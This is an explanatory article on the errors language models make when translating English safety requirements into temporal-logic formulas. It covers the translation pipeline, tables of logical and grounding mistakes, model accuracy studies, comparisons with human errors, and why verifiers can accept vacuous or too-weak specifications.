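# Errors language models make when turning safety requirements into formal specifications, and how accuracy scores can mislead

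## How a written safety requirement becomes a formula

A formal specification is a requirement written in a logic with exact meaning, so that a program can check a system against it. Engineers usually write safety requirements in ordinary English first. For example, an aircraft's landing gear may move only when all three gear doors are locked open, or a car must raise an alert one second after the driver leaves the seatbelt unbuckled. Turning such sentences into formulas takes specialists a long time. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reports that organisations usually skip formal analysis as a result, or keep it for the few requirements where the effort seems worthwhile. This has led to interest in using large language models to do the translation.

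Writing a requirement as a formula makes it possible to prove that it holds in every situation the model of the system allows, whereas a test checks only particular situations. *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, by Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, lists aviation, healthcare, cars and nuclear control as sectors whose software needs that degree of assurance.

Either a model checker or a runtime monitor does the checking. A model checker takes a mathematical model of the system and searches for a run of the model on which the formula is false. If one exists, the model checker returns it to the engineer as a counterexample. A runtime monitor evaluates the formula state by state as the real system operates, and raises an alarm if the formula is violated. Neither check involves the English sentence or what the engineer meant by it. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal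 Verification* (2019) makes the same point about proofs of programs, which rest on the assumption that the formal specification faithfully captures the intended property.

### Traces and temporal operators

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced temporal logic to computing. Pnueli treated an execution as a sequence of states, each reachable from the one before by a permitted transition. He concentrated on claims that something holds throughout an execution and claims that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows. Operating systems were part of his motivation, because they are not supposed to halt and so have no final output to judge. The same is true of most controllers in aircraft and medical devices.

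A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a trace, which is the sequence of states in one possible run of a system. The smallest formulas are atomic propositions, which are basic statements about one state, such as p for "the pressure is high" and v for "the valve is open". The connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) combine them within a state, and temporal operators relate one state to later ones.

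The table below shows each state as a list of the propositions true in it, or a dash if neither is true. LTL traces are infinite, so the last state shown repeats forever.

| Formula | Meaning, judged from the first state | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X v ("next") | v is true in the second state | –, v, – | v, –, – |
| F v ("eventually") | v is true now or in some later state | –, –, v | –, p, – |
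| G v ("always") | v is true in every state | v, v, v | v, v, –, v |
| p U v ("until") | v becomes true at some point, and p is true in every state before that | p, p, v | p, p, p |
| p W v ("weak until") | as for "until", except that v may never come, provided p stays true forever | p, p, p | p, –, v |

The two versions of "until" differ on the trace p, p, p, where the pressure stays high and the valve stays shut. W allows this to continue forever, but U requires the valve to open eventually.

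That difference reflects a general division between safety and liveness properties. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined a property as a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions are in the set. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", and any execution that violates it has an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the violation. A liveness property requires some "good thing", and any finite beginning of an execution can be continued so that the good thing happens. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the "until" formula p U v combines the safety property p W v with the liveness property F v.

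What engineers call a safety requirement is not always what logicians call a safety property. "The landing gear shall eventually extend" is important for flight safety, but it is a liveness property. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, because there is then a definite moment at which the gear is late.

Deadlines are awkward to express in LTL because it counts steps rather than seconds. An engineer has to fix the length of a step and then write one X per step. Metric temporal logic instead attaches time intervals to the operators, so G(p → F[0,2] v) means that whenever pressure is high, the valve must be open at some point within the next two time units. Signal temporal logic also has time bounds, and its basic statements are comparisons on measured quantities, such as "pressure above 8 bar". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies,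 covers language-model translators for signal temporal logic designed for robots and other software-controlled machinery.

### The pressure and valve requirement

One requirement will serve as the example throughout: "Whenever the pressure is high, the valve shall be open at the next step." Its reference formula, the expert-written formula against which one would score a model's output, is

G(p → X v)

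From the inside outwards, X v means that the valve is open one step later. The implication p → X v is false only in a state where the pressure is high and the valve is not open one step later. G extends this to every state of the trace. Here are two traces, again with the last step repeating forever:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A, pressure | normal | high | high | normal |
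| Trace A, valve | shut | shut | open | open |
| Trace B, pressure | normal | high | high | normal |
| Trace B, valve | shut | shut | shut | open |

Trace A satisfies the formula because the pressure is high at steps 2 and 3 and the valve is open at steps 3 and 4. Trace B violates it because high pressure at step 2 requires the valve to be open at step 3, but it doesn't open until step 4. Because the requirement is a safety property, a monitor could already raise the alarm at step 3 of trace B.

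The formula also sets no limit on how long the valve stays open, so a valve that never shuts satisfies it. Any trace on which the pressure is never high satisfies it too. The engineer has to decide whether the requirement should allow these cases, because a checker cannot determine that.

### From sentence to formula

Some translators have a language model do the whole translation in one prompt. Newcomb and Ochoa, for example, gave each of six models from 2025 (GPT 5.2, GPT 5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and a Llama 3.3 Nemotron model) two worked examples and a requirement, and asked for a formula with a short explanation of which phrase became which part of it. Other systems divide the work into steps. These steps are also useful for thinking about single-prompt translators, because an error can occur at each step.

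The first step is *lifting*, which replaces the phrases that describe states with placeholders. The example becomes "Whenever P1, P2 at the next step." This keeps the structure of the sentence, but the model no longer has to process terms about valves and pressures.

The *translation* itself then turns the skeleton into a logical structure. "Whenever" becomes G with an implication, and "at the next step" becomes X, which gives G(P1 → X P2).

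*Grounding* connects the formula to an actual machine by linking each phrase to the right variable or signal of the system, so that P1 might become `tank_pressure_high` and P2 `relief_valve_open`. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) explain in *GinSign* why a model checker cannot start without this step. The checker works on a model with states, permitted transitions and a labelling that lists the atomic propositions true in each state. A placeholder absent from the labelling has no truth value in any state. Their example is a robot that must find "the bookbag" and deliver it to "shipping", where the system's names for these are `backpack` and `loading_dock`. A translator can get the order of the two tasks right and still produce a formula that refers to nothing in the system.

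*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), which introduced test problems for the separate steps, reports that three GPT models were notably less accurate at grounding than at the other steps. A common grounding method converts the phrase and every entry in the project's glossary into numerical vectors, then picks the entry closest to the phrase. Because some entry is always closest, this method picks a wrong one when the right signal is missing from the glossary.

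The last step is a *syntax check*. A parser checks whether the operators and brackets form a legal formula, and if they do not, the model can try again. Meng, Lorch and colleagues, in *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, built a pipeline with all of these steps at GE Aerospace Research and tested it on 19 landing-gear requirements, using Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2024. One requirement concerned a door that stays closed for more than seven seconds after the command to open it. With a step of one second, the formula had to list seconds one to eight. The model listed one to six and then eight twice. The formula is syntactically valid, but because it omits the seventh second, it demands a fault signal even when the door was no longer closed at that second, provided the sensor shows a closed door again at the eighth.

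GE's motive was that its engineers made little use of their existing analysis tool because it accepts only highly structured input. NASA's FRET tool, as Newcomb and Ochoa describe it, avoids guesswork by taking requirements in a restricted form of English and converting them into metric temporal logic. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) lists further trials on car software at Bosch, hardware designs and smart electricity grids. The Bosch trial used Req2Spec, a language-processing tool, which correctly formalised 71% of 222 requirements. These are mostly research projects and industrial pilots. In ordinary industry, human experts still do most of the translation into LTL by hand, according to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025).

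### Why a wrong formula can stay silent

Suppose a model translates the example as G(p → F v), with "eventually" in place of "at the next step". The formula parses, and its propositions refer to the right signals. If a controller always opens the valve two steps after the pressure rises, the model checker will correctly prove that the controller satisfies the formula. But the controller still violates the requirement, because its runs include trace B, which the requirement forbids.

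The same mistake is worse in a runtime monitor. It turns a safety property into a liveness property, which no finite period of operation can violate. The valve could stay shut under high pressure for a month and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

Grounding errors can also make a formula pass without testing anything, a problem known generally as vacuity. If p is linked to a signal that is never true in the model, every trace satisfies G(p → X v), whatever the valve does. Specialists call this antecedent failure, and according to *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), it was the problem that first made them take vacuity seriously.

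During model checking, at least, engineers are more likely to notice a formula that forbids too much than one that allows too much. If a formula forbids too much, the checker reports acceptable behaviour as a counterexample, and the engineer who reviews it suspects the formula. A formula that allows too much produces no such false alarm, so engineers have no reason to inspect it.

Recent evidence that this happens in practice comes mostly from a neighbouring field, the verification of programs written by language models. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and gives the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. The function's specification requires only that the result be zero or more, so the verifier accepts the function even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

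Vempaty and colleagues also reran another group's published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a standard set of small programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no statement of what the result should be. That figure reflects the method's prompt, whose example also lacked such a statement, so it is weak evidence about the model's ability. Results from their own pipeline are more informative, because every accepted program had to refer to an explicit specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the accepted programs still failed hidden tests. They acknowledge that some of these failures may not come from a bad specification, but the verifier had accepted a proof in each case.

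*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined what happens when a model is given faulty code. In a minority of cases, the model's specification let the verifier accept that code. This still happened with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, among other models. Usually the model had followed the code and written the fault into the specification, and less often the specification was just too loose.

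For translation from plain sentences, Dantas and colleagues report the same split between form and meaning. Leading models produce syntactically correct LTL more than 90% of the time, but they capture the intended property far less often. The widest gap they cite is in a different formal language, one for planning problems. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote 96.1% of its problem descriptions in valid syntax and got the meaning right in 24.8%. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap, but a syntax check would not show whether they have.

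## Mistakes in logic and time

A translation can link every phrase to the right signal and pass the parser but still describe the wrong behaviour, because the operators that join the phrases are wrong or misplaced. The table below gives seven such mistakes. As before, p means high pressure and v means an open valve. The table also uses o for "the operator has overridden the system". Two letters together, as in pv, mean that both propositions are true in that state, and the last state again repeats forever.

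| Mistake | Requirement | Wrong formula | Right formula | Trace that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed implication | The valve may be open only if the pressure is high. | G(p → v) | G(v → p) | v (wrongly allowed) |
| "And" for "if-then" | Whenever the pressure is high, the valve shall be open at the next step. | G(p ∧ X v) | G(p → X v) | – (wrongly forbidden) |
| Missing "always" | The same | p → X v | G(p → X v) | –, p, – (wrongly allowed) |
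| "Eventually" for a deadline | Whenever the pressure is high, the valve shall be open within the next two steps. | G(p → F v) | G(p → (X v ∨ X X v)) | p, –, –, v (wrongly allowed) |
| "Unless" as plain negation | Once the pressure is high, the valve shall stay open unless the operator overrides. | G((p ∧ ¬o) → v) | G(p → (v W o)) | pv, – (wrongly allowed) |
| Strong until for weak until | The valve shall stay shut until the pressure is high. | ¬v U p | ¬v W p | – (wrongly forbidden) |
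| Wrong scope | Whenever the pressure is high, the valve shall be open at the next step. | (G p) → X v | G(p → X v) | p, – (wrongly allowed) |

A formula is *too weak* if it allows every trace the correct one allows and others too, and *too strong* if it allows only some of them. Writing "and" for "if-then" makes the formula too strong, and so does using the strong until. Engineers will usually notice the mistaken "and" quickly, because G(p ∧ X v) is false of any system whose pressure is ever normal. The missing "always", the open-ended "eventually", the misread "unless" and the misplaced bracket all make the formula too weak, so a model checker raises no false alarm. A reversed implication wrongly allows some traces and wrongly forbids others. In the first row, it allows an open valve at normal pressure, which the requirement forbids, and forbids a shut valve at high pressure, which the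 requirement allows.

### Error counts for six models

Newcomb and Ochoa recorded how often recent models make such errors. They took 15 requirements involving behaviour over time from PURE, a public collection of requirements documents. Six models each translated every requirement five times in separate sessions, producing 450 formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa had written a reference formula for each requirement but used it only as a guide. They judged the outputs by hand and accepted any formula that matched the requirement's meaning.

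| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in five attempts | Agreement between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% | 0.50 |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% | 0.43 |

The last column shows the share of pairs of attempts that produced the same formula, ignoring the choice of letters and redundant brackets. GPT 5.2 scored lowest there partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. Each figure in the first column is based on 75 formulas, so GPT 5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is about one formula.

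Newcomb and Ochoa also noted why they rejected each wrong formula:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement missing from the formula | 32 |
| Badly formed proposition | 29 |
| Formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Missing temporal operator | 18 |
| Proposition defined but never used | 12 |
| Proposition written in the negative | 8 |
| Implication that the requirement does not contain | 7 |
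| Misused logical or temporal operator | 6 |
| Wrong syntax | 2 |

In total, the roughly 115 wrong formulas contain 137 errors, since some have more than one. A parser would have caught almost none of them. About 54 concern logic and time, and most of the others are omissions or faulty propositions. This division is rough because the categories overlap. For example, a missing G can also make a formula true when the requirement is violated.

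The real number of structural errors may be higher. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted all 30 translations of their first requirement, including GPT 5.2's (f ∨ ¬a) → X e, the one they print. This formula has no outer G, so it constrains only the start of a run, which would be right only for a requirement about start-up. They also describe a U b as true if a holds "at least until b becomes true", which omits the condition that b must eventually become true. Their list of operators has no weak until, so they could also have accepted a strong until in the wrong place.

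### The exception that most models left unenforced

Two of the 15 requirements, Req 6 and Req 8, accounted for about 40% of the wrong formulas. The models got Req 6 right in 17% of attempts and Req 8 in 27%.

Req 6 allows manual override of an automatic control mode, except during EMCON and HERO, which are military restrictions on radio emissions. GPT 5-mini's translation was typical:

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X m)

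Here a means that the automatic mode is selected, e that EMCON is in force, h that HERO is in force, and m that the system permits manual override. During EMCON, e is true, so the left side of the implication is false and the whole implication is true whatever the system does. A system that permits override throughout EMCON therefore satisfies the formula, even though the exception is meant to prevent this.

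To forbid it, the implication has to run from the permission to the conditions for it:

G(X m → (¬e ∧ ¬h))

GPT 5-mini's formula allows a trace in which e and m are true in every state, while the second formula forbids it. Newcomb and Ochoa describe the error as an implication in the wrong direction. One could also say the models translated only half of the sentence. On a natural reading, the requirement makes override available in normal operation and unavailable during the restrictions, so the formula needs both implications.

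Under Req 8, only the person who started a call may talk, and everyone else may only listen. Many outputs again omitted part of the requirement, usually by covering only the talker or only the listeners.

Repeated attempts helped little with either requirement. In five tries, only two of the six models ever got Req 6 right, and only three ever got Req 8 right. Single attempts at Req 4 succeeded 63% of the time, but every model produced a correct formula at least once. Errors on Req 4 look like slips that vary from run to run, whereas most models misread Req 6 in the same way every time. A majority vote over several runs would help with slips, but it would still select a misreading that a model repeats.

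Newcomb and Ochoa had rated the difficulty of each requirement before the test, and the ratings turned out to be a poor guide. From their published rates, the average success on a single attempt works out as follows:

| Rated difficulty | Requirements | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 98% |
| Medium | 4 | 64% |
| Hard | 5 | 75% |
| Very hard | 3 | 66% |

Req 6 was only "medium", while Req 10 was "hard" and every model translated it correctly on every attempt. Req 10 describes a failed setup followed by new attempts until one of several stopping conditions occurs. The sentence is long, but its phrases correspond directly to an implication and an "until". Req 12 contains many propositions and still reached 87%, for much the same reason. Req 14 looks simple, but translating it requires working out how receiving a message, checking it, finding an error and correcting it depend on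 one another, and the models succeeded 67% of the time.

People seem to have judged difficulty by how much a sentence contains. For the models, it mattered more whether the wording already showed the structure of the formula. Words of permission and exception, such as "allowed except" and "only", don't show it well. Newcomb and Ochoa proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and 15 requirements are too few to test it, but it suggests that reviewers should check short sentences carefully too.

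### Missing operators and "unless" in spacecraft requirements

Other structural errors become more prominent in longer industrial sentences. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* used 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that turns the craft or its solar panels towards the Sun and one that manages propulsion. The requirements averaged 43.7 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 15.3 in the academic test sets, and 63% had at least two layers of nested logic, compared with 10% in the academic sets. Two annotators independently wrote each reference formula, and a senior engineer reviewed it. GPT-4o translated 49 of the 112 requirements correctly (43.8%) when asked directly, without examples.

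The paper dissects two of the failures. In the first, a navigation system in its valid mode has an output that "will be set" to one of four computations. GPT-4o wrote, in outline,

G(valid → (A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ D))

which requires one of the four settings in the same state. The reference puts F before each setting, because the system may need time to choose. A trace on which the mode becomes valid at step 1 and the output is set at step 2 satisfies the reference and violates GPT-4o's formula, so that formula is too strong. The reference has a weakness of its own, though, since F would also allow the system to take an hour.

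The second requirement concerns a system that computes its angles from two navigation modules. It must use a weighted average of their readings unless it switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. With d for dual-module operation, w for using the weighted average, s for the switch and g for GPS, the formulas are:

- GPT-4o: G((d ∧ ¬s ∧ ¬g) → w)
- Reference: G(d → (w U (s ∨ g)))

GPT-4o treated "unless" as a negated condition that applies separately at each moment, whereas the reference formula treats it as the end of a period that has begun. If dual-module operation lapses at step 2 without a switch or a GPS signal, GPT-4o's formula no longer requires anything, but the reference still requires the weighted average to continue.

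However, the reference contains a mistake from the table above, which shows that experts get "until" wrong as well. Because it uses the strong until, it is false for a flight on which both modules work throughout, the average is always correct and GPS never returns. The requirement surely allows such a flight, and replacing U with W would fix the formula. With that correction, the two formulas have the same truth value whenever dual-module operation continues until one of the two exits occurs. GPT-4o did lose some of the sentence's structure, but in practice this matters in fewer cases than the paper implies.

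The paper attributes the wrong outputs to misread timing, confused conditions, lost nesting, wrongly identified propositions and ambiguity in the requirement. Misread timing and lost nesting each made up nearly half of GPT-4o's errors. The annotators excluded requirements with explicit time limits, such as "within 5 seconds", so the test can't measure how often models replace a deadline with "eventually".

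### Finding the parts and combining them

In the same test, GPT-4o's output contained 98.5% of the propositions in the reference formulas. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same kind of gap, with 97.5% of the propositions but 34.8% of the formulas.

A likely reason is that the two tasks depend on different amounts of text. A model can recognize "GPS signal is restored" as a condition from those few words alone. To place it correctly, the model has to decide which earlier clause the condition limits, how long that clause stays in force and whether the whole rule applies at all times. The evidence for these decisions may be at the other end of the sentence, or absent, as when "will be set" implies a delay without mentioning one. The paper adds that models write formulas from left to right. After GPT-4o began its formula by joining all three conditions with "and", it had no good place left for an "until".

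Results from the paper's own method, Req2LTL, support this explanation. The model splits the sentence step by step into a tree. The tree's branches are scopes ("always", "in valid mode") and relations ("if-then", "until"), and its leaves are atomic propositions. Fixed rules then turn the tree into a formula, so the model never writes one. Accuracy was 88.4% with GPT-4o and 86.6% with DeepSeek-V3. Without the tree, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 65.2%. It was even lower, at 58.9%, when the model had to produce the tree from a single prompt, so the gain depended on working in steps as well as on the tree format.

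The 13 remaining failures came from vague requirements. One required a control system to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible". The model used F, which allows any delay, but the experts wanted X, which means the next time step. Engineers corrected all 13 formulas within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the tree.

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the idea that models reason better in English than in temporal logic. In its system, the model rewrites a requirement in restricted English, and fixed rules then convert that into logic.

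The contrast between parts and whole is limited because the 98.5% measures only whether the expected propositions appear, and doesn't count superfluous ones. Newcomb and Ochoa examined how the models defined their propositions and found 29 badly formed ones, nearly as many as the omissions.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.2 on sentences in which placeholders already replaced the propositions, such as "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)", so the model only had to translate the logic and timing. It still got 65% of the structurally simplest sentences wrong, and 50% of those in each of the two more complex groups. On the simplest sentences, 52.9% of the errors were confused operators and 41.9% were errors of scope or nesting. The share of errors involving "and", "or" and "if-then" rose from 7% to 25% as sentences became more complex.

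One of their examples is a scope error in a logic with time intervals. Restated for the valve, the reference was G(p → G[3,12] v), which means that whenever the pressure is high, the valve must be open from 3 to 12 time units later. GPT 5.2 wrote G[3,12](p → v), which applies the interval to the whole rule. If the pressure first becomes high at time 20 and the valve stays shut, this violates the reference but satisfies GPT 5.2's formula, which covers only times 3 to 12.

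The same model had scored 83% in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, which used sentences from real documents and accepted any formula that fitted the meaning. Wang and colleagues required equivalence to a single reference, and some of their sentences are so clumsily worded that they can be read in two ways. In the interval example, "this scenario" must hold "for the first 3 to 12 time units", and that interval could well apply to the whole rule. Their error rates therefore probably overstate how often models make mistakes on ordinary requirements. Their breakdown still shows that structural errors remain when a model does not have to find the propositions itself.

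### Events and states

Another mistake concerns whether a condition describes a state or a change of state. "When the pressure is high" can mean at every step with high pressure, or only at the step where it becomes high. The formulas are:

- State: G(p → X v)
- Change: G((¬p ∧ X p) → X X v)

In the trace –, p, pv, p, the pressure rises at step 2 and stays high, but the valve is open only at step 3. This trace satisfies the second formula, which checks the valve only once after the rise. It violates the first because the pressure is still high at step 3 and the valve is shut at step 4.

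*ReasonSTL* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's most frequent error in signal temporal logic was mistaking a state for an event. In 30 of 75 wrong outputs, the model added a "rise" or "fall" event because of wording such as "rises above", although the requirement only meant that a value was beyond a threshold. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tested seven models with repeated feedback on their formulas. On 81 requirements with nested time conditions, the failures that remained after feedback were mainly confusions of events and states, wrong scope, and time windows that started from the wrong moment.

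Sometimes the English is ambiguous about when a condition should trigger a response. Mendoza and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that must pull the aircraft up on "exceeding sensor limits". Their model produced two versions of the condition. "Upon" triggers the response when the limit is first exceeded, and "whenever" triggers it at every step where the limit is exceeded.

### Which of these errors people make

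Many of the same errors appear when people write temporal logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic (LTL) before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. When translating English into LTL, the groups got 47%, 28% and 47% of the formulas wrong, respectively. They made fewer errors explaining formulas in English (23%, 15% and 24%).

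The table gives the categories and their total counts in 398 written formulas. The last column lists a model that made a similar error in the studies above.

| Human error | Example | Count | Similar error in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" missing or added | G(x → y) for G(x → G y) | 64 | GPT 5.2 |
| Other missing constraint | F(x ∧ X G ¬x) for "x holds exactly once" | 42 | – |
| Wrong or extra temporal operator | (G x) U y for x U y | 25 | GPT 5.2 |
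| A different but reasonable reading | ¬x ∧ F x for F x ("x will turn on") | 19 | GPT-5.4 |
| Right condition at the wrong step | x ∧ y for x ∧ X y | 17 | GPT-4o |
| Wrong connective or proposition | x ∧ y for x → y | 17 | GPT 5.2 |
| "Eventually" missing or added | x for F x | 13 | GPT-4o |
| Weak and strong until confused | F y ∧ (x U y) for x U y | 2 | – |
| Missing brackets | x ∧ y → z for (x ∧ y) → z | 2 | – |

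Five more answers were too muddled to classify. Some people in the survey also assumed that x U y requires x to stop when y starts, but only when they were reading formulas.

The most common human error was leaving out "always", which happened in at least one answer to every question. Ordinary English probably encourages this, because a sentence such as "the valve opens when the pressure is high" states a general rule without the word "always", and the writer has to add the G operator. People and models also make similar errors with events and states. When asked to formalize "Blue will turn on", some people required the light to be off first, much as GPT-5.4 turned a threshold into an event.

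The error in the "exactly once" example is harder to spot. F(x ∧ X G ¬x) requires a state where x is true and after which x is never true again. The trace x, –, x, – satisfies it even though x is true twice, because x is never true after the second time. A correct formula is ¬x U (x ∧ X G ¬x), which rules out any earlier x. Twelve of the 57 students made this mistake, as did several of the researchers.

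In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the survey material to test seven models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models mainly misplaced operators or nested them wrongly, and sometimes swapped G and F. Omissions, the largest category in Newcomb and Ochoa's tally, have no close counterpart in the human data, perhaps only because the survey sentences were short and left little to omit.

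Expertise reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested people at a research symposium on temporal logic, and 34% of the formulas they wrote were wrong. The survey covered LTL and a variant for runs that end. It also found a new misreading, in which people took X X x to mean that x holds in both of the next two states, when it means only that x holds in the second.

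The confusion over "until" matters most for people who review a model's output. People rarely made this mistake when writing formulas, but in the 2022 survey half of the first student group and nine of the 11 later students read x U y as allowing y never to happen. A reviewer who makes the same mistake would read ¬v U p as "the valve stays shut until the pressure is high" and approve it, even though the formula is false whenever the pressure stays normal.

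## Mistakes in content, names and numbers

A formula with every operator in the right place can still impose the wrong requirement if a part is missing, invented or linked to the wrong signal, or if a number is wrong. The table gives an example of each mistake, with signal names in code type.

| Mistake | Requirement | Wrong formula | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Whenever the pressure is high or the tank is overheating, the valve shall be open at the next step. | G(`pressure_high` → X `valve_open`) | The valve may stay shut while the tank overheats at normal pressure. |
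| Dropped actor | The landing gear may retract only if both pilots have confirmed. | G(`gear_retracting` → `captain_confirmed`) | The captain can retract the gear alone. |
| Invented condition | Whenever the pressure is high, the valve shall be open at the next step. | G((`pressure_high` ∧ `auto_mode`) → X `valve_open`) | The valve may stay shut in manual mode. |
| Two names for one signal | The valve shall be open when the pressure is high, and shut during maintenance. | G(`pressure_high` → `valve_open`) ∧ G(`maintenance` → `valve_shut`) | The rules conflict if the pressure rises during maintenance, but the checker finds no conflict. |
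| One name for two signals | Whenever the inlet valve is open, the outlet valve shall be open. | G(`valve_open` → `valve_open`) | The formula is true of every system, including one whose outlet never opens. |
| Clause packed into one proposition | Whenever the pressure is high, the valve shall be open at the next step. | G `valve_responds_in_time` | The timing rule is hidden inside a name, where the checker cannot examine it. |
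| Wrong threshold | The alarm shall sound whenever blood oxygen is below 90%. | G(`oxygen` < 80 → `alarm`) | A patient at 85% gets no alarm. |
| Wrong unit | Above 10,000 feet, the cabin pressure system shall be on. | G(`altitude` > 10000 → `cabin_pressure_on`), with altitude in metres | The rule applies only above about 32,800 feet. |
| Wrong deadline | The brake shall engage within 500 milliseconds of an obstacle warning. | G(`obstacle` → F[0,500] `brake`), with time in seconds | The brake may take more than eight minutes. |

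### Missing and invented conditions

Dropping part of a requirement can make the formula too weak or too strong, depending on where the part belonged. The left side of an implication determines when the rule applies, and the right side determines what must then hold. The landing-gear formula omits one of two things that must hold, so it is too weak. The tank formula omits one of two alternative triggers, so it applies less often and is also too weak. If the requirement had applied only to a tank with high pressure *and* overheating, omitting the second condition would have made the rule apply more often, and the formula would be too strong.

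An invented condition has the opposite effects. On the left side, `auto_mode` restricts the rule and makes the formula too weak.

Omissions were the most frequent error in Newcomb and Ochoa's tally, and they can also leave out an actor. Many formulas for their requirement about a call left out either the caller or the listeners. A formula that merely permits the caller to talk is true even when everyone talks at once.

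### Names and propositions

Some of the models in the same study defined separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" instead of using one proposition and its negation. A checker treats two propositions as independent unless someone links them, so it allows a trace on which both are true. In the maintenance example, a state with both `valve_open` and `valve_shut` true satisfies both rules. If the second rule used ¬`valve_open` instead, no state could satisfy both demands, and a check for conflicts would find the problem.

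The models also often combined several behaviours in one proposition, or built a change into it with wording such as "the system state changes to". No sensor reports a value like `valve_responds_in_time`, so an engineer would have to write code to compute it, and that code would contain the timing rule that the formula was supposed to make exact. Other requirements about the valve could not reuse the proposition. Newcomb and Ochoa thought the formulas were often better than the propositions in them, and suggested giving the model a list of propositions in advance, though this would mean extra work for the engineer.

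Models can get names wrong even when they are given a list of definitions. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) a definition of every proposition along with each requirement. The models' main failure was to write formulas with names that did not match the definitions or did not appear in them.

Models make more mistakes when names are misleading. In *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models …*, Xu and Wang (2025) tested five models from 2024 on an invented language for querying tables, which the models had to learn from examples. The most common error was a wrong function name with the right inputs. When Xu and Wang gave the functions misleading names, such as `bottom_k` for a function that selects the highest entries, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81% to 53%. The models tended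 to write the name that fitted the meaning instead of the one in the examples. A signal called `valve_off` that is true when the valve is open could cause the same mistake, though newer models may do better.

### Thresholds, units and deadlines

Numbers often need conversion before they can go into a formula. *ReasonSTL* gives this example in signal temporal logic:

F[0,1800](`altitude` > 3048 ∧ `speed` ≥ 102.89)

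The numbers come from half an hour, 10,000 feet and 200 knots, converted to seconds, metres and metres per second. An error in any of these conversions would not change the formula's structure.

Such errors were common even for GPT-5.4. Of its 75 wrong outputs, 26 contained a numerical or unit-conversion error, and 26 used a signal name that differed from the reference (an output could have both). Some of the name differences were harmless, such as `rotational_speed` for `rpm`, so the second count overstates the number of real errors.

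One reference formula was wrong. The requirement said a robot arm had to stay within 5 centimetres of a target, but the formula allowed only 5 millimetres in each direction. An arm 2 centimetres off target would meet the requirement but violate the formula. A model that converted the distance correctly would therefore not match the reference.

Ordinary software can do the arithmetic. The translator in *ReasonSTL*, a small model with 4 billion parameters, calls separate tools to convert units and durations. But a tool that turns 10,000 feet into 3,048 metres cannot determine whether the system records `altitude` in metres. The model or an engineer has to look that up in the system's documentation.

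Deadlines in LTL similarly depend on the length of a time step, which is almost never given in the requirement. "Within two seconds" means two steps if a step lasts one second, but twenty if it lasts a tenth of a second. If a model writes the formula for one-second steps and the system uses tenth-of-a-second steps, the formula gives the valve only 0.2 seconds to open.

### Grounding step by step

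GinSign, the grounding system that English and colleagues built, starts from a *signature*, which is a list of everything a formula may refer to. The signature contains predicates (such as `deliver`), constants (such as `bench` and `loading_dock`) and types that determine which constants fit which predicates. Take the phrase "drop off the long chair to the loading dock", from a test about a warehouse robot:

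1. The model picks a predicate from the list. "Drop off" becomes `deliver`.
2. The program looks up what `deliver` needs, which is an item and a location, and discards all constants of other types.
3. The model picks a constant for each place. "Long chair" becomes `bench`, and "loading dock" becomes `loading_dock`.

The result is `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`. The warehouse has 5 predicates and 82 constants, so choosing in stages leaves far fewer options than choosing among complete combinations, and it rules out impossible ones, such as delivering the loading dock to the bench. The choices are simple enough for BERT, a small language model from 2018 that classifies text.

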